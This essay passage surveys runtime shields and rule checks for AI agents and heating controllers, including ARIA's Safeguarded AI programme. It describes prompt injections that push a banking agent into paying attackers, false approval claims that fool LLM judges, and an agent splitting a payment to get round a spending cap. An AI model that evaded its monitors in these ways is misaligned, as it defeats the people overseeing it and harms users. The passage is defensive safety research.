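The spending cap is easier to enforce than the temperature limit, because the shield can calculate spending by simple addition, while room temperature also depends on details such as draughty window frames. Limits on advice are much harder to enforce. If an agent tells someone to halve the dose of a medicine, the harm depends on that person's health, what else they take and whether they follow the advice. The agent's operator can't observe most of this and has no equation to predict the rest.

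### Limits that a program can check exactly

Ray's example is an assistant with three rules: it may send each recipient at most a fixed sum per day, it must send nothing after the user withdraws permission, and it must never email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list. A shield can enforce the payment rule with a running total for each recipient, and the withdrawal rule with a single yes-or-no record. The email rule also requires recognising personal data in free text, and any system that does this makes mistakes.

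Ray proves that a check before each action can enforce exactly those rules whose violations show up after finitely many actions, if the software can keep the necessary records. These rules are called safety properties, and Alshiekh and colleagues' shields enforce them. The check can't enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it can't take back a payment if the confirmation never arrives.

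Agents are easier to shield than heating controllers in one way, because a blocked tool call usually leaves everything as it was, whereas a room gets colder when the heater is off. Agents lose this advantage halfway through a task. If the agent has already cancelled a customer's flight and the shield then blocks the new booking, the customer is left without a flight.

Projection works less well for general-purpose agents. Suppose an agent may send at most $100, has already sent $70 and proposes to send another $40. The nearest allowed payment is $30, but paying three-quarters of a bill may be useless. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, therefore search for a nearby call that preserves the user's intention, and prove that the policy allows it.

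Some rules also have to depend on what the agent has already done. *Sapien* (2026) gives the example of the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". A list of allowed tools can permit payments only in general. A rule that tracks earlier actions can require the agent to look up last week's transactions, then allow a payment only to a sender and for an amount found in those transactions.

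Zheng, Wu and colleagues (*ActPlane*, 2026) measured how many written rules a program could check. They collected the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for coding agents and found 1,361 rules. About 17% concerned only reasoning or communication, such as explaining a change before making it. The rest concerned something that software can observe, but only about a quarter of those contained everything a program needs to check them. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" leaves out which command runs the tests.

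Only about 22% of the rules could go straight into a shield. Most of the others needed facts about the project, which someone can look up, so a shield could eventually enforce a much larger share. Most of the rules are about orderly programming, though, and the share might be lower for rules about avoiding harm.

What the shield can observe depends on the agent's tools. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule against uploading a file that the agent copied from a confidential list and has not rewritten since. If the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files, the shield can follow each file. If the agent has only a general command line, the shield receives every action as a string of text and can enforce the rule only approximately. Zheng and colleagues instead enforce rules in the operating system, where a command is visible even if it runs inside a script that the agent wrote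 earlier.

### Tests of rule-based enforcement

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is an early language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a fixed action or prompt a language model to reconsider. This last response is not a shield in the strict sense, because its result depends on a learned component.

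The researchers first gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions covering 25 kinds of danger. The agent tried to run code for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. Two categories, which accounted for 58 programs, had nothing to flag because the agent had not written the faulty code the instructions asked for. The rules flagged 91% of the remaining programs. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary. They had written the rules from descriptions of the same 25 dangers, so the result applies to known dangers and gives little idea of how the rules would handle new ones.

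In a second test, an agent controlled a household robot. Adding rules cut the share of hazardous tasks it completed from up to 79% in a category to zero, and lowered its success on safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which lets the robot pour liquid only onto objects on a list of those that may get wet, covered 96 of the hazardous cases. This works because a kitchen contains a limited number of things to pour water on.

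Checking a rule took less than 3 milliseconds, while an average coding task took 25 seconds. Writing the rules takes far longer, so Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write them. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code, but some covered only the files named in the examples. o1 also turned a vague instruction about unsafe pouring into a ban on all pouring. In the driving test, the hand-written rules prevented law-breaking in all eight scenarios, while o1's did so in five. *Tether* cites a follow-up from the same group, ProbGuard, which tries to predict violations before they happen.

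Much of the later work uses simulated customer service. The agent receives a written company policy, but the booking software carries out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that 78% of a small model's failures in an airline test produced no error message. For example, the agent had cancelled a ticket it was not allowed to cancel, and the record showed no sign of a problem.

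With four fixed checks added, the share of tasks completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with new random seeds gave nearly the same gain. With a stronger model, GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that test wasn't repeated. Shields usually reduce performance somewhat, but here the blocked action was often the one that would have made the task fail.

Nearly all of the gain came from one check, which tested whether a booking could be cancelled and was right all 161 times it intervened. Another check was right only 5% of the time, but an engineer who looked only at the overall result would have kept both. The checks added little in a retail test where the shop's software already blocked forbidden requests, just as a shield adds little to a heat pump whose built-in timers already prevent rapid cycling.

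Reddy and colleagues' software also allows a call if the check crashes. This is reasonable in an experiment, because a programming error then can't block legitimate work. It would be the wrong choice for a payment limit, because the limit would not apply whenever the check crashed.

Sankar and colleagues tested their checks with five small open models. Without the checks, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls; with the checks, they carried out none. Task success did not change significantly when the agent received a hint and the rule it had broken. *Soteria* (2026) gives a blocked agent more help by providing a previously verified plan it can return to, similar to the backup plan in a predictive safety filter.

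### From written policy to enforceable rules

An exact check enforces whatever rule it contains, even a wrong one. *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that a rule set can always give the same answer for the same input and still be wrong or incomplete. Companies write their policies for people, so someone has to translate them into rules that software can check.

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model translate policy clauses into rules and counted the mistakes. The clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. Another rule would have required the customer's approval to look up a flight's status. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail rules for faults of this kind.

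With the surviving rules in place, the share of the agent's changes to bookings or orders that violated the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline test and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail test. The airline agent also made fewer changes, 116 instead of 353, but completed at least as many tasks. The airline test's starting figure drops from 66.3% to 36.8% under a more permissive reading of one clause about when the customer has to confirm a change.

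In a banking test, one rule proved both too strict and too lenient. Attackers hid instructions in text that the agent read, telling it to send them money. The rule allowed payments only to people the user had named or had dealt with before, and it cut the attacks' success rate from 46.5% to zero. It also blocked payment of a legitimate bill whose account number appeared only on the bill itself. In 8 of 288 cases, the rule allowed a payment the user never asked for, because the agent sent the attacker's payment to someone the user had paid before.

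Nobody has an exact test for whether a policy has been translated correctly into rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that the policy and the rules should agree on every decision, but says this can't be checked directly because natural language is ambiguous. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses an indirect test. A language model that has not seen the original policy describes each rule in words, and the software compares that description with the policy clause the rule came from. This can find a rule with the wrong meaning, but not a situation the policy's writers never considered.

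### When the check needs judgement

For a limit such as "send no personal data" or "do no harm", engineers can use a language model as the judge. They then have to choose between missing more harmful actions and blocking more harmless ones. Ray tested 23 judges on 97 ordinary requests and 35 harmful ones. He set each judge's threshold with a version of conformal prediction, the method that set margins in the Lausanne lecture hall. When the permitted miss rate was 10%, one of the better judges missed 1% of the harmful requests but blocked 78% of the ordinary ones. At 5%, every judge had to block every request.

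The 5% result is partly due to the small sample. Each threshold was based on half of the harmful requests, 17 or 18 of them, and the method needs at least 19 to certify a 5% miss rate. More examples would help, but they would not remove the other weakness Ray found. One short false claim of approval in the text raised the miss rate of 8 out of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points, whereas a false claim in text would not change the thermometer reading that a heating shield uses.

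Errors also accumulate over a task. If a judge has a 5% chance of missing each harmful action, independently of the others, and an agent proposes 20 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. A spending cap doesn't accumulate errors this way, because it blocks every payment that would exceed the limit.

*Sapien* notes that even a detailed rule language generally can't permit only appropriate behaviour. A rule can require an agent to read a document before emailing a summary, but no formula can check whether the summary is faithful. Broad limits on agents therefore end up relying on a learned judge, which has the same weakness as a learned comfort model.

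### Language models that run the heating

A language model that controls heating is a useful intermediate case, because it is a new kind of controller subject to the same limits as earlier ones. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Four reached the pilot stage, and none reported sustained use in a building. The review rates three as nearly ready for practice and the other 63 as research only. Almost half of the 66 were about writing building simulations, which doesn't involve controlling equipment.

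In one of the real trials, a model received heat maps of an office, sensor readings and comments from the people working there, and chose the temperature settings. *ThermoLLM* (2026) describes what appears to be the same trial, in which energy use fell by 47.9% and dissatisfaction by 26.3% from the baseline. The energy saving is several times the 13% average that Khabbazi and colleagues found in the more reliable commercial trials, so wasteful earlier settings may account for much of it.

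The shield for such a controller needs no new theory, because its calculation doesn't depend on where a proposal comes from. But a language model may give different answers to the same question. Neubauer and colleagues cite a study in which the recommendations varied from run to run, so testing the controller once on a given winter is not enough.

A language model could also affect the shield in ways that an ordinary heating controller cannot. Neubauer and colleagues suggest near-term trials in which language models clean up a building's sensor names under human supervision. Suppose the model swaps the sensor labels of a living room at 20.3 °C and a kitchen at 22 °C. The living room's shield now reads 22 °C and lets the room cool well below its limit, although the model never sent a heating command. An engineer who gives an agent such tasks has to prevent it from changing the shield's own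 list of sensors.

### A model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending the approach to AI systems in general. In this design, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

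In the small example of the hot-water tank's shield, the world model is a game with 602 states, the specification is the rules about overflowing, running dry and valve wear, and the program that deletes unsafe states serves as the verifier. For an AI system that deals with people, though, the world model has to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and the obvious objection is that nobody knows how to write such a model.

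Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model doesn't have to be complete, because how much detail it needs depends on the specification and the system's purpose. The tank example supports this, since its model leaves out energy altogether. But the reply works best when the specification is narrow. Guaranteeing that an agent never sends more than $100 a day requires no model of people, but guaranteeing that its messages never cause serious harm requires a model of everyone who might read them.

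A model can also be wrong, as in the Belgian trial, where a shield with a few simple equations still blew a breaker. The proposal is to make the model cautious by including more possibilities than can really occur. This worked for the tank, but in the example room it left no safe state once the opponent could open a window at any time. Sending an email raises the same problem. If the model lets the recipient respond in any way, some response is disastrous and no email is safe. The modeller can exclude the disastrous responses, but then the guarantee depends on those responses never happening. The proposal also allows a set of world models instead of one, which helps if at least one of them is right.

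In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme based on these ideas, Ammann adds two replies. First, AI systems can do much of the work of building models and finding proofs, because a small trusted program can check even a proof that was very hard to find. Second, software can compare observations with the world model's predictions during operation and report when they differ. Heating engineers can make the same comparison from a shield's log, and in both cases it misses errors in anything nobody measures. Ammann accepts that as proofs become easier, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine.

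The approach has its best record when the system being modelled is a computer. Ammann cites seL4, the formally verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by test teams on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. A program's text determines its behaviour far more exactly than a builder's drawings determine a wall's heat loss.

The programme, also called Safeguarded AI, has moved in this direction. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, is funding it with £59 million. The programme originally aimed to show AI working under mathematical guarantees in business and safety-critical settings, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". In November 2025 it stopped a planned phase of machine-learning research. Dalrymple, who then led the programme, explained in an interview with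 ARIA (2025) that he expected many of the necessary AI capabilities to arrive soon without that research. Ammann writes that £18 million went to mathematical tools instead, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

ARIA also cancelled the planned second phase of work on physical systems, although the first-phase projects will run to completion. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the main application is now cybersecurity, with eight projects sharing £22 million. The aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android phones. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

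ARIA says it made the change because of the speed of AI progress, so the change is not evidence that modelling physical systems failed. But the programme will now provide less evidence on whether guarantees can extend from software to power grids or supply chains. It was never likely to settle whether guarantees can cover an agent's advice to a stranger.

### An agent that understands its shield

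A heating learner, such as the one that came to prefer the overestimated heater, finds errors in its shield's model over many trials, with no information that a shield exists. A capable language-model agent can find such errors much faster. Within one task, it can read the message that explains why a call failed, work out the rule and choose its next action accordingly.

Telling an agent which rule it broke often helps. With four of the five models that Sankar and colleagues tested, the agent completed more tasks when a refusal came with the broken rule and a hint than when it came with no explanation. The agent also repeated fewer blocked calls. Engineers can't explain a limit to a learned heating controller, so they have to use penalties and gradients.

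The same knowledge can also lead an agent to obey the rule but defeat its purpose. Suppose a user wants to pay a supplier $300 and the cap is $100 per recipient per day. An agent that knows the cap may pay $100 on each of three days. This may be fine if the cap is meant to limit the damage from a stolen password, but not if it is meant to ensure that a manager sees every large payment. The shield can't distinguish these cases because the rule doesn't include the cap's purpose.

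It also makes shields harder to test. The margins in heated buildings were based on past errors, which mostly depend on the weather and the occupants, and the weather does not react to the shield. But an agent's next proposal may depend on what the shield has just blocked. Ray constructs two agents that behave identically without a shield, so data from unshielded runs cannot distinguish them. The judge is equally accurate for both, but after the first block, one agent stops and the other proposes a new violation.

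Ray found signs of this by running the same 389 tasks with and without a judge. With one judge, 34 attacks succeeded only when it was absent and 5 only when it was present. With another, the numbers were 29 and 22, so that judge created almost as many successful attacks as it prevented, though chance may account for some of these differences if the agent's choices vary between runs. In a larger test, the better judge cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4% of runs, but it blocked 78% of all calls, and task success fell from 25% to 18%.

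Engineers can make a shield depend less on the agent's cooperation. In Yu and colleagues' system, the rules use facts only from the tools and the user, never from the agent's own statements. Zheng and colleagues load the most important rules before the agent starts, and the agent can add stricter rules but can't weaken the preloaded ones. Limiting the number of attempts also helps when the shield relies on a judge that can make mistakes. If the judge independently misses 5% of harmful proposals, the chance that at least one gets through is 64% over twenty tries, but 14% if the agent is stopped after three.

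These measures still work only if the agent can't reach the shield's rules, records or measurements. In a house, nobody has to test the equivalent condition, because a heating controller can't move the thermometer.
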